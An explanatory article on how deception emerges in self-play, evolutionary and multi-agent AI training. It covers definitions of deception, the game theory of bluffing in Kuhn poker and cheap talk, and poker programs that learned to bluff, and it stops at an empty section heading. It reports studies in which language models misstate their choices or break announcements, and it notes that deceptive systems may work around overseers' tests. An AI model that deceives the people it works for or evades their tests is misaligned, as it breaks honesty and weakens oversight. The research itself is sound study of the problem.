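# Deception that emerges without human examples in self-play, evolutionary and multi-agent systems

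## What counts as deception, and what counts as learning without human examples

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can deceive, as an animal or a person can, by behaving in a way that leads someone else to act on something false. The best-known cases come from language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to write by predicting how human text continues. That text is full of lies, excuses, flattery and honest mistakes, so the obvious explanation is that these models picked up deception from people. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of systems that have learned to deceive, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told CNN that an AI much smarter than humans would be very good at manipulation because "it would have learned that from us". Researchers have also reported bluffs, hidden information and false signals from systems that learned without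 human text or any other record of what people do, which suggests that copying people is not the only way a system can come to deceive.

Some well-funded companies now want to build AI that relies much less on human examples. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) describes a London start-up, valued at $5 billion in its April funding round, that hopes to reach superintelligence through trial-and-error learning. Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer that method, has cofounded Oak Lab. Its goal, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". Whether such systems would be more honest depends partly on what counts as deception and what counts as learning without human examples.

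### How the training methods work

Imitation means training a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour, such as text, dialogue or the moves of a game. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a paper on how language-using AI can go wrong, describes the procedure for text. A program gives the model every word of a sentence but the last, and treats the last word as the right answer. Over a very large number of these exercises, the model's internal settings change until its guesses resemble what people wrote. This training treats the recorded word as right even when the sentence is false, so language models often repeat popular errors. Park and colleagues give the example of models saying that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis.

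Reinforcement learning does not need examples to copy. The system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. Kahn compares this to operant conditioning, the shaping of an animal's behaviour through rewards, and notes that the person training the model decides what earns the reward. The system learns to maximise the expected value of a sum, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward depends on whether a signal is true only if a designer makes it do so, and training makes a false signal that raises the total more likely, as it does any other action that raises it.

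*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. This gives a system the opponents it needs to learn to compete. When training starts from random settings, both sides play badly at first and improve together, so when one side stumbles on a trick, the other has to learn to counter it.

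In artificial evolution, an experimenter might start with a hundred small programs that steer robots, score each one on a task, copy the best performers with random changes, and repeat this over many generations. The population changes because some variants are copied more than others, even if no program learns anything during its run.

Reinforcement learning, self-play and artificial evolution can all start from random settings and use no recorded human behaviour, which is usually called training from scratch. They can also start from a model that has already learned to imitate people, so readers cannot tell from the method's name alone whether human examples were used.

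### Deception by effect and deception by intent

Biologists needed a definition of deception that did not depend on an animal's thoughts, which they could not inspect. According to *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, at least 52 species of bird perform broken-wing displays, in which a healthy parent runs with one wing askew and draws a predator away from the nest. *Alignment of Language Agents* adopts a definition from Searcy and Nowicki's work on animal signals that fits such cases. A signal is deceptive when a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller; the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and X is not the case. For the bird, Y is the trailing wing and X is an injury. Chasing the bird would make sense for a fox if the bird were injured, and the chase benefits the bird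 by protecting its nest.

The clause about benefit separates deception from error, since a false signal that brings its sender nothing is a mistake. In animals, benefit means evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure, but AI researchers write the reward themselves and can check whether the receiver's response raised the sender's reward. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, quoted in *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), adds that the receiver must be worse off, but *Alignment of Language Agents* also counts white lies as deception.

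Park and colleagues define deception similarly. A system deceives when it regularly causes others to believe falsehoods in the service of some outcome other than accuracy, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. They do not require the system to have beliefs or goals in any literal sense.

Many philosophers would object to defining deception without intent. They argue that the word would then cover too much. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Without the requirement of intent, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive, and so would a woman who mentions a talk on Lewis, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a friend who thinks she means C. S. Lewis. These are fair objections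 to the dictionary definition, which mentions only causing a false belief, but they do little to weaken the biologists' definition, because neither the object nor the woman gains anything from the mistake.

Ward and colleagues applied the intent-based definition to machines in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023): one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it. They illustrate this with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its own type and chooses to defend or retreat. A second agent sees that choice, but not the type, and decides whether to attack. The second agent gains from attacking only if the signaller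 is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

A weak signaller that retreats reveals its weakness, is attacked and ends with 1 point. If it defends, it looks like the strong majority, escapes attack and ends with 2. If the second agent would never attack, whatever it saw, the weak signaller would do better to retreat, for 3 points against 2. Defending therefore benefits it only by influencing the other agent's decision, and this dependence is what Ward and colleagues mean when they say that it *intends* to prevent the attack. They also define belief by behaviour. The second agent believes that the signaller is strong because it acts as it would if it had observed strength, and would act differently if it had observed weakness. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) can therefore call their definition of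 deception functional as well, although it contains the word "intentionally".

The remaining disagreement is over whether a deceiver must itself act on what its target will believe, or whether it is enough that selection or learning favoured the behaviour for its effect on the target. Natural selection shaped the stick insect's body because the shape fools predators, but no insect adjusts its shape to what a bird believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, put the insect at the bottom of a scale adapted from research on animals. Conditioned deception comes next. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, when it may only have learned that whining leads to the garden. At the top is the poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. An owner could test the dog by being plainly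 sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting from habit and not from any idea of what its owner believes.

Smith and colleagues want detectors for the top level only because, they argue, ordinary measurement and retraining can deal with a bad habit, while a system that reasons about its overseers may work around their tests. That restriction suits their purpose but would be odd in a study of where deception comes from. *Catch me if you can*, a study of free-living mice, reports the psychologist Robert Mitchell's original scale, which places behaviour learned through conditioning on a separate level just below intentional deception. Much of what reinforcement learning produces may belong on that level. For such systems, a more useful definition of deception is behaviour that leads another agent to act on something false and that persists because it has this effect. This definition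 leaves open whether the system could invent a new lie in an unfamiliar situation. It also leaves open the game-theory question of whether a bluff still deceives an opponent who knows exactly how often to expect one.

### Forms of misleading behaviour

Concealment keeps information from another agent without suggesting anything false. For example, someone might hide a section of the newspaper so that a housemate doesn't read about an earthquake. Some philosophers call this "negative deception", while others reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that being ignorant is different from being mistaken. Concealment is harder to distinguish from deception when silence carries a meaning. If a lookout always shouts when the police come, silence means that no police are coming. *Alignment of Language Agents* similarly counts withholding a signal as deception because people expect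 a cooperative AI to speak up.

A false signal leads the receiver toward a particular false belief. When a man who is not a police officer wears a police uniform, people take him for one and obey him. The signal can be something other than a statement, like the uniform, or it can be a true statement. Someone with a doctorate in history may book a table as "Dr." hoping that the restaurant will expect a wealthy physician.

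Bluffing means acting as if your position were stronger or weaker than it is. A job applicant with no other offers bluffs by asking for a week to think it over, as a sought-after candidate would. A card player with a strong hand bluffs by betting low so that the others don't fold.

Broken promises are harder to classify. A customer who takes goods on a promise to pay on Friday has deceived the shopkeeper if she never planned to pay, but not if she planned to pay and then lost her job on Thursday. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) shows that the classification can greatly change the measured rate of deception. In the study, agents built on language models announced their next move in a competitive game, and each announcement was compared with what the agent then did. Even without permission to lie, the agents departed from 44% of their announcements. However, promises of peace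 followed by an attack made up only about 0.4% to 2% of announcements. Most of the other mismatches were threats that the agents did not carry out or attacks on a target other than the one announced, which could also result from a change of plan.

In all these examples the victim is the other party to the deal or the game, but it can also be the judge. *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans* studies footballers who dive to deceive the referee. An AI system similarly misleads a judge when a person or an automatic test scores its work and the system earns the score by looking successful.

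### Three kinds of human input

No AI system learns without any human contribution. People can supply recorded behaviour for it to imitate, and they also write the rules and the reward. *Alignment of Language Agents* calls this second contribution the designer's specification, and includes in it the environment, the reward function and the learning algorithm. A program that teaches itself chess without seeing a human game still depends on people to specify how the pieces move and what counts as winning. A few lines of code can state the aim of chess exactly, but for most tasks outside games, designers have to reward some measurable stand-in for what they want.

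Human judges are another source. They score what a system does rather than giving it examples to imitate. In principle, a system could start from random settings, learn only from these scores and never see a person lie, yet still learn a good deal about what convinces people. *Alignment of Language Agents* discusses debate, a proposed training method in which two AI agents argue before a human who picks the winner. The paper favours the idea but acknowledges that it is sometimes easier to convince people of a simple lie than of a complicated truth.

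Learning counts as imitation only if the system learns from recorded behaviour. This is easy to forget with chatbots, because their training combines imitation with human judgments of their answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) identifies two main drivers of learning in current general-purpose AI: predicting how a text continues and giving answers that human labelers will like. It treats imitation and reward as separate routes to dangerous behaviour.

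### Three questions for every case

Lists of deceptive AI systems seldom make it clear whether training used recorded human behaviour. Park and colleagues divide their cases into special-use and general-purpose systems. The special-use group includes both Pluribus, a poker program, and Cicero, which negotiates in natural language in the board game Diplomacy. This division doesn't separate systems that started from scratch from those that started from human data, so readers have to check each case.

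*Did the rules reward misleading or hiding directly?* If an experimenter rewards a robot for staying out of sight and the robot learns to hide, the result is little evidence of whether deception arises without being rewarded directly. In poker, by contrast, the rules reward winning chips, and bluffing is one of several ways to win them, although the rules also make bluffing possible by keeping each player's cards private. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, note that some reinforcement learning deliberately builds in deception.

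*Did a control show that the behaviour persists because it changes what others do?* A false message by itself could be noise. Chen and colleagues propose three signs that it is not: the signal becomes more likely as its reward increases, it recurs in similar situations, and interfering with it changes what the receiver believes and does. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, used a control of this kind. In their study, 18 language models played simple two-player games and sent the other player a message about their own choice. In one version, the other player chose before the message was sent, so a lie could achieve nothing. In others, they changed the points so that the players' interests no longer clashed. Every model misstated its choice in at least some conditions, and the models generally did so more often where a lie could help.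 These models had learned from human text, so they fail the test of origin, but the design would work just as well for a system trained from scratch. Taylor and Bergen also report the criticism that much research on AI deception relies on anecdotes or lacks control conditions.

A stricter control changes the training itself. Sahbane and colleagues used a minimal form of reinforcement learning to train a signaller on their war game against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and it learned to feign strength when weak. When they trained it with the link from its action to the opponent's decision removed, it learned the honest policy. The training used no recorded human behaviour, and the reward had no term for misleading anyone. The researchers acknowledge that this is a toy game whose best policies can be worked out on paper. The method is also limited when a signaller can earn points only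 by influencing the other agent, truthfully or not. This was the case in their second game, where the signaller learned nothing with the link removed.

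## Why the best strategy can include bluffs and false signals

In the war game that Sahbane and colleagues used, a weak signaller could always pretend to be strong, because most signallers were strong. Card players with weak hands can seldom do this, because an opponent who sees them bet on every hand will start to call, which means matching the bet and comparing hands. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides a way to calculate how often a player should bluff. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In some games every equilibrium includes bluffs, so a system that only tries to win has a reason to bluff even if it has never seen anyone do it.

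### Poker with three cards

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved a very small game of this kind, now known as Kuhn poker. Two players each put one chip into the pot (the ante) and draw one card from a jack, a queen and a king. The first player either bets one more chip or checks, which means betting nothing. After a bet, the second player calls or folds, and folding gives up the pot. After a check, the second player either checks too or bets, in which case the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss.

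A player should never call with the jack, which cannot win, or fold the king, which cannot lose. Betting with the queen is pointless, since a jack will fold and a king will call. The table gives the probabilities for the remaining choices, where *a* can be any number from 0 to 1/3. Kuhn numbered the cards 1 to 3, and *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on poker-playing programs, lists the same solution for jack, queen and king.

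| Card held | First player bets at once | First player calls after checking | Second player calls a bet | Second player bets after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | *a* | never | never | 1/3 |
| Queen | never | *a* + 1/3 | 1/3 | never |
| King | 3*a* | always | always | always |

A first player with the jack loses her ante of 1 if she checks, whatever card her opponent holds. If she bets, half the time her opponent has the king and calls, and she loses 2. The other half of the time her opponent has the queen, and calls one time in three and folds two times in three. She loses 2 when the queen's holder calls and wins 1 when they fold, so she breaks even on average against the queen. Her average from betting is ½ × (−2) + ½ × 0 = −1, the same as from checking.

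The second player, when holding the queen, also does equally well by calling or folding. Since the first player bets with the king three times as often as with the jack, three bets in four come from a king. Calling wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average loss of 1, the same as folding.

Bluffing with the jack lasts, even though it earns no more than checking, because the balance corrects itself. If the first player almost stopped bluffing, the queen would do best to fold to every bet. A jack that bet would then lose only ½ on average, so bluffing would beat checking. If the first player bluffed too often, the queen would call every time, and each bluff would lose 2. These incentives push a system that learns by trial and error back towards the equilibrium rate from both sides, although in practice it may overshoot and circle around that rate.

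The profit from bluffing comes in other hands. If the first player always bets the king and never the jack, an opponent with the queen knows to fold to any bet, so the king wins only the ante. If she sometimes bluffs with the jack, an opponent with the queen will sometimes call, and the king wins 7/6 of a chip on average. We can use Kuhn's table of payoffs to calculate how much she loses by never bluffing. In equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, because having to act first is a disadvantage. If she always bets the king, never bets the jack and otherwise plays as well as possible, she loses 1/9 against a good opponent, twice as much.

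She can avoid bluffing without lowering her average result by setting *a* = 0. She then checks every hand, including the king, so her checks reveal nothing about her card. Kuhn called checking the king "underbidding", and poker players call it slow-playing. The second player has to bluff sometimes, because his only equilibrium strategy is to bluff with the jack one time in three after a check. If he never bluffs, his average gain of 1/18 becomes a loss of 1/18 against the best reply.

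The known equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker, which adds a fourth card, the ace, also contain both bluffs and slow-played strong hands, according to *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025).

### How often to bluff

The queen's choice leads to a general rule. Suppose the pot holds *P* chips and a player bets *b*. The opponent risks *b* by calling, and wins *P* + *b* if the bet is a bluff. If a share *q* of bets are bluffs, calling gains *q*(*P* + *b*) − (1 − *q*)*b* on average. This equals zero, the same as folding, when

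*q* = *b*/(*P* + 2*b*).

Kuhn's pot holds 2 chips and his bet is 1, so one bet in four should be a bluff, as the table implies. A bet the size of the pot allows one bluff in three bets, and a bet twice that size allows two in five. Larger bets allow a higher share of bluffs because they make calling more expensive, but with a single round of betting that share stays below half.

In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson derive the same balance for a player who holds either a certain winner or a certain loser. The opponent should fold with probability *b*/(*P* + *b*), where *b* is the bet and *P* is the pot, so that bluffing and checking are equally good for a player with the losing hand. But if the bettor holds the winning hand often enough, at least two times in three for a pot-sized bet, she can bet every hand and the opponent should always fold. The war game is similar.

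Ferguson and Ferguson also analyze bluffing over two rounds of betting. When bets are pot-sized and strong hands are reasonably rare, their formulas imply that five in nine first-round bets come from losing hands. If the opponent calls, a bluffer bets again only two times in five, which reduces bluffs to the usual one in three bets in the second round. The bluffer can bluff so often in the first round because an opponent who calls may face another, larger bet.

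The finding that good poker requires bluffing predates Kuhn. *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, traces the mathematics to a 1938 book by Émile Borel and to the 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that founded much of game theory. In both models, each player receives a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand, and the higher number wins. Borel's first player must either bet or fold. With a pot-sized bet, she can play perfectly by betting every hand above 1/4, while her opponent calls only with hands above 1/2. Her bets with hands from 1/4 to 1/2 are bluffs, since they lose whenever the opponent calls. They make up a third of her bets, as the rule predicts.

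Von Neumann let the first player check and compare hands, as in real poker. For a pot-sized bet, she should bet with the best two-ninths of her hands and the worst ninth. Again a third of the bets are bluffs, but now they come from the very worst hands. Those hands would almost never win if both players simply showed their cards, so she gives up very little by bluffing with them, whereas a middling hand could win that way and would be wasted as a bluff.

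In this model, the player's card determines whether she bluffs, so she never needs to randomize. She is unpredictable only because her opponent cannot see the card. In *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, Norman shows that this no longer holds if she can choose among many bet sizes, and constructs an equilibrium in which weak hands bluff at random.

Hidden cards and opposed interests are not always enough to make bluffing worthwhile. Kuhn showed that it also depends on the size of the bet relative to the ante. When the bet is between one and two antes, the first player stops bluffing but the second still does. Once it reaches two antes, neither player has any reason to bluff. With an ante of 1 and a bet of 2, a second player who holds the jack after a check faces a king half the time, and a bluff then loses 3. Against a queen, a bluff wins 1 at most, if his opponent folds. Bluffing therefore loses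 him at least 1 on average, and checking loses him exactly 1. He now bets only with a king, so his bets are honest even though the players' interests are still opposed.

### Whether an expected bluff deceives

*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) describes the equilibria of Kuhn poker as containing "some elements of deceptive behavior". One could object that nobody is fooled, because each player knows how often the other bluffs and already plays the best response.

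Let *a* = 1/3 and suppose the second player holds the queen in sixty hands. The first player will have about thirty kings and thirty jacks, and she will bet all the kings and ten of the jacks. The second player puts the chance that she has a king at one half before a bet and three quarters after one. Over the forty bets his estimate is right, since thirty are made with kings. But in the ten hands where she bets a jack, the bet makes him more confident that she has a king, and he folds in most of them.

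Brian Skyrms's definition of deception, the most influential one in this debate, applies to the single hand. Under this definition, which Fallis and Lewis quote in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises that of a false one. It deceives if this happens systematically and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures benefit and expense against what would have happened if the receiver had known the truth.

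The bluff meets every part of this definition. It lowers the probability that a second player with the queen assigns to his opponent holding the jack, from 1/2 to 1/4. If he had known about the jack, he would have called and won 2. In equilibrium he only breaks even against the bluff, and the bluffer gains the 2 he misses. The bluff doesn't mislead a second player who holds the king, because nobody bets the queen and he knows the bet must come from the jack.

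In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Joel Sobel calls a message deceptive if a different message would have brought the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. Betting with a jack is deceptive by this definition too, because checking would have misled the opponent less. Sobel argues that in zero-sum games where an informed player moves first and the other watches, equilibria in which players randomise are typically deceptive.

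Sobel also explains why expecting a lie sometimes makes it harmless. If every seller exaggerates quality by the same amount, buyers can subtract the exaggeration and learn the truth, so the sellers lie without deceiving anyone. The poker player can't make this kind of correction because he knows that one bet in four is a bluff but not which one.

#### What counts as misleading

Fallis and Lewis, who broadly agree with Skyrms, think his test for misinformation is too broad. They imagine a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. You lift one cup and find nothing, so the chance that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Since the ball is under only one of them, the probability of a false possibility has risen, and Skyrms's test counts the empty cup as misinformation even though you have correctly ruled out a cup. They propose instead that a signal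 misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. The queen-holder has only two possibilities to consider, so when the probability of the true one falls, he is worse informed by every reasonable measure.

The correction matters in one of Skyrms's own examples, which Fallis and Lewis retell as a story about mating. Females of three types signal to males, who choose between dry land, the water and the beach. Land-living and amphibious females both do best on the beach, but males would do better on land with land-living females and in the water with amphibious ones. Both types send the same signal, and the male responds by choosing the beach, which earns him 8. He would have earned 10 had he known her type, so the signal counts as deceptive under Skyrms's test when an amphibious female sends it. But the male has only learned from it, correctly, that she is one of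 two types. Across the three types, he averages about 8.7 with these signals and 6.7 without any.

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez treats sender and receiver as joint managers of a communication channel that has to serve both their interests. He argues that Skyrms's definition counts some fully cooperative ways of running the channel as deceptive. Skyrms had used such signals to answer Kant, who held that universal deception is impossible. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) replies that these signals only leave the receiver less well informed than he could have been, which is concealment rather than deception.

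Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. The stricter test does not always count this as deception, though most people would call it a textbook case. Suppose that a male at first thinks a mate and a predator equally likely, and thinks it even more likely that nobody is there. If mates and predators always flash, a flash rules out the possibility that nobody is there and leaves the other two equally likely. His probabilities are now more accurate than before, even if the flash came from a predator. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash misled males when the mimicry was new, but not once males had adjusted to it. Their later *Animal deception and the content of signals* comes closer to the common view, offering a new account of what signals mean under which mimicry does mislead.

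Poker avoids this problem because players bet strong hands more often than weak ones, so most bets are not bluffs. If the first player bet jacks and kings equally often, an opponent holding the queen would still see a one-half chance of facing the king after a bet, and he would call, so the bluff would fail.

#### What counts as a benefit

The benefit clause should rule out accidents, but Fallis and Lewis show that Skyrms's version does not always do so. In one of their games, a sender earns 4 from a misleading signal and would have earned 0 if the receiver had known the truth, so she benefits by Skyrms's measure. But she could have earned 12 from an uninformative signal. Selection or learning would remove the misleading signal, so when it does appear, it may just be a mistake.

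They therefore look for a benefit that would keep the signal in use. The jack is a hard case for this standard, because betting it earns exactly what checking it earns. Across the whole strategy, however, bluffing does benefit the second player, who would lose money by giving it up. The case is weaker for the first player, who could check every hand and do equally well. Fallis and Lewis discuss a similar example and still call it deception, because the misleading strategy does at least as well as any other and better than full honesty. Another reason to count bluffing with the jack as deception is that its frequency depends on its effect on the opponent. Bluffs come back when opponents fold too readily and disappear when they call too often.

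Fallis and Lewis would drop the requirement that deception leave the receiver worse off, partly to allow for white lies and partly because the receiver's loss doesn't explain why the sender keeps signalling.

Their own example of deception in equilibrium is less convincing than poker. It uses the mating game again, but now land-living females send the first of two signals seven times in nine and amphibious females send the second seven times in nine. A male who receives the less usual signal from either type is misled about her type, but this changes nothing because he takes both types to the beach whichever signal he receives. If deception means leading another agent to act on something false, this example doesn't count, whereas the poker bluff does because it makes the queen-holder fold.

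Two other definitions don't depend on whether the receiver's beliefs get worse. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls a use of a signal deceptive if receivers would stop responding to the signal were that use more common. Bluffing with the jack fits, because a player holding the queen would call every time if the bluff were more frequent. Under McWhirter's definition in *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, as Fallis and Lewis explain it, a sender deceives by using a signal differently from the average sender, as a rare liar does among honest people. If everyone bluffs with the jack equally often, then nobody deceives. A program that plays against exact copies of itself would also never count as deceiving, however often it bluffs, which is a good reason not to use this definition here.

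### When messages cost nothing

A bet can inform an opponent because the player who makes it loses her stake if she is wrong. A player who announced "I have the king" would risk nothing, so her opponent would have no reason to believe her. Economists call such free and unverifiable messages cheap talk.

In a zero-sum game, cheap talk cannot help either side. If a message led the receiver to a choice that was better for the sender than the one he would have made anyway, that choice would be worse for the receiver, and he could protect himself by ignoring the message. If it led to a choice that was better for the receiver, the sender would do better to say something meaningless. Economists call the result a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver learns nothing worth acting on from the messages.

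Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender and a receiver whose interests partly conflict. The sender knows a number, such as the cost of a project, and the receiver chooses an action that affects them both. They want similar actions, but the sender always wants a somewhat higher one. Crawford and Sobel found that, in equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the possible numbers into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true one. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, later corrected parts of the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

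Suppose a department needs between £0 and £100,000, with every amount equally likely. The finance office wants to grant exactly what the department needs. The department wants £10,000 more than that, and both sides mind large errors much more than small ones. If the office believed exact figures, a department that needed £50,000 would ask for £60,000, so the office cannot believe them. It can believe two vaguer messages, "low" for needs under £30,000 and "high" for the rest. The office then grants the middle of the range, £15,000 or £65,000. A department that needs exactly £30,000 would like £40,000. Both grants miss that by £25,000, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. Departments that need less prefer "low" and those that need more prefer "high".

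If the department wanted only £5,000 extra, three messages would be possible. If it wanted £25,000 extra or more, no message would convey any information. Crawford and Sobel generalize this pattern, proving under further assumptions that the receiver does better in the best available equilibrium as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

The department's freedom to exaggerate hurts both sides. On average, the department would do better if it could bind itself to report the exact figure, because the small extra grant it hopes for is worth less than the accuracy it gives up. A promise to report accurately would not be enough, because once the office believed it, the department would gain by exaggerating.

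In this example, conflict makes the message vague but not necessarily false. "More than £30,000" is true whenever the department says "high". Sobel shows that every outcome of the Crawford and Sobel model can arise this way, with a truthful sender. The vagueness can still do harm. A department that needs £31,000 gets £65,000, when the office would have preferred to give it £15,000. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another approach, dating from 1981, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie.

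False statements appear when senders in different situations send the same message. Sobel gives a simple case with two states, which we can call safe and dangerous. The sender always says "dangerous" when there is danger and sometimes when there is none. This cheap talk has the structure of a bluff. In another case, which Sobel takes from Morgan and Stocken, the receiver doesn't know whether an adviser shares his interests or is biased. Honest advisers make everyone's advice more believable, which gives biased advisers more opportunity to deceive.

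### When false signals survive

Suppose foragers can switch on a light to show where food is. A forager gains 10 by following a light to food and loses 2 on a wasted trip. If a share *p* of the lights are true, following gains 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when more than one light in six is true. If thirty lights a day are true and sixty are false, a follower wastes two trips in three but still gains 300 − 120 = 180 over ninety trips, or 2 per trip, so following every light is better than staying at home.

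More generally, if a receiver gains *g* by responding to a true signal and loses *c* by responding to a false one, it should keep responding until the share of false signals reaches *g*/(*g* + *c*). For the lights this limit is 10/12, or five in six. The same formula gives the poker rule. Folding the queen saves 1 chip against a king and gives up 3 against a jack, since it turns a win of 2 into a loss of 1, so the limit is 1/(1 + 3), or one in four. Fallis and Lewis mention animals that give alarm calls to scare rivals away from food or mates, and here the limit can be very high. If an animal loses a mouthful of food by fleeing and a hundred times as much by ignoring a real predator, it should flee even when ninety-nine alarms in a hundred are false.

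The example leaves out why any lights are true. Some foragers may be feeding relatives, there may be enough food to share, or a light may come on near food whether or not the forager wants it to. Without a reason like these, no light would be worth following, so a false one would attract nobody. Researchers have given evolved robots a similar problem, with real lights.

Deception in these models requires three conditions. First, the sender must know something that the receiver does not. In chess both players see the whole board, and Sobel notes that deception cannot occur in the equilibrium of a game in which everyone sees everything. Second, their interests must sometimes conflict. Sobel proves that when interests coincide completely, no equilibrium message harms the receiver. Third, the receiver must still gain by responding, despite the false signals. Total conflict removes this gain when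 messages are free. Some of it remains in poker, because betting puts chips at risk and a player with a stronger hand is less likely to lose them.

These conditions make deception possible but not certain. In Kuhn's game with larger bets, the first two conditions hold, but the best strategy never bluffs because a caught bluffer loses too much. Cheap-talk games also always have a babbling equilibrium, in which signals are ignored, even when both sides would gain from communicating. A system that starts from random settings may therefore never develop a signal that other agents heed, and so would have no signal to falsify.

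Deception can also be temporary, so a study that examines only the final generation can miss it. Fallis and Lewis describe a version of the mating game with only two signals, in which land-living females at first use one signal and the other two types share the second. Amphibious females do better by using the first signal, so more of them use it each generation. Males who receive it are misled while its meaning is changing, but eventually all amphibious females use it, and it simply means "land-living or amphibious".

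## Poker programs that taught themselves to bluff

Kuhn's three-card game is small enough to solve by hand, but most poker games are not. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, shares up to five more with the opponent, and can bet any amount up to all of their chips. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) puts the number of decision points at about 10¹⁶¹. No program can visit them all, so it has to practise on a simplified version of the game. The programs that beat top professionals in 2017 and 2019 bluffed after practising against themselves, without records of human play.

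### Counterfactual regret minimization

Both programs used versions of counterfactual regret minimization, a procedure Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). A program using it plays both sides of a game and keeps a running total for every action in every situation a player can distinguish from the others, such as holding the jack and acting first.

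In each round, the program calculates what the player would earn on average in that situation by always taking a given action, while everyone's other choices stay the same. It then subtracts what the player's current strategy earns there. The difference, measured in chips, is the regret for not having taken the action, and it is negative if the action would have earned less. The program multiplies this regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would allow the situation to arise, and adds the result to the total.

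The totals then determine the next strategy. If *R*⁺(*a*) is the total for action *a*, with negative totals counted as zero, the program takes action *a* with probability

*R*⁺(*a*) / (the sum of *R*⁺ over all available actions).

If no total is positive, it chooses at random, which is also how it starts.

Noam Brown, who built both of the later programs with Tuomas Sandholm, compares the method to the way people learn poker. In an article carried by Portside, he describes one player asking another how they would have responded to a raise instead of a call. A human opponent may not give a straight answer. A program playing against a copy of itself can work out the answer, as Facebook (2019), Brown's employer at the time, explains in its account of the second program.

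Take a first player who holds the jack in Kuhn's game. To keep the sums short, suppose that kings always bet and always call, that queens fold to every bet, and that a player who has checked a jack folds if the opponent bets. The program is still choosing at random with the jack, so it bets half the time. A bet loses 2 against a king and wins 1 against a queen, for an average loss of 0.5. A check loses the ante of 1. The half-and-half mixture loses 0.75, so betting has a regret of +0.25 and checking has a regret of −0.25. Only betting has a positive total, and in the next round the program bets every jack. (The multiplier here is the one-in-three chance of drawing the jack. It is the same for both actions, so it does not affect the choice.)

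The program has started to bluff, although nothing in it represents a lie. It stores the number of chips gained and lost, and the same rule makes it bet both jacks and kings.

The first round also changes how the program plays the queen. When the program bets every king and half its jacks, one bet in three is a bluff. Calling with a queen would lose two-thirds of a chip on average and folding loses 1, so in the second round the program calls every bet with a queen. Each bet with a jack now loses 2, when checking would have lost only 1. This adds 1 to the jack's total for checking and nothing to its total for betting, since the program was already betting every jack. The totals are now 0.75 for checking and 0.25 for betting, so in the third round the program bets one jack in four. At that rate, calling with a queen loses 1.2 on average, more than folding does, so the queen's totals begin to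 move back towards folding.

The strategy can keep swinging like this from round to round, but Zinkevich and colleagues proved that its average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, as long as players never forget what they knew earlier in the hand. After three rounds, the average is still far from equilibrium. The program in the example has bet 58% of its jacks on average, while no equilibrium has the first player bet more than a third of them. The guaranteed limit on the remaining regret shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving that limit takes four times as many rounds.

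Zinkevich and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. The game has just under 10¹⁸ states. They grouped similar cards to reduce this to about 1.65 × 10¹² states, then ran two billion rounds in less than 14 days on four processors. Within the simplified game, even a perfect opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the program, compared with 750 thousandths from a player who always folds.

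### *Learning to Bluff*

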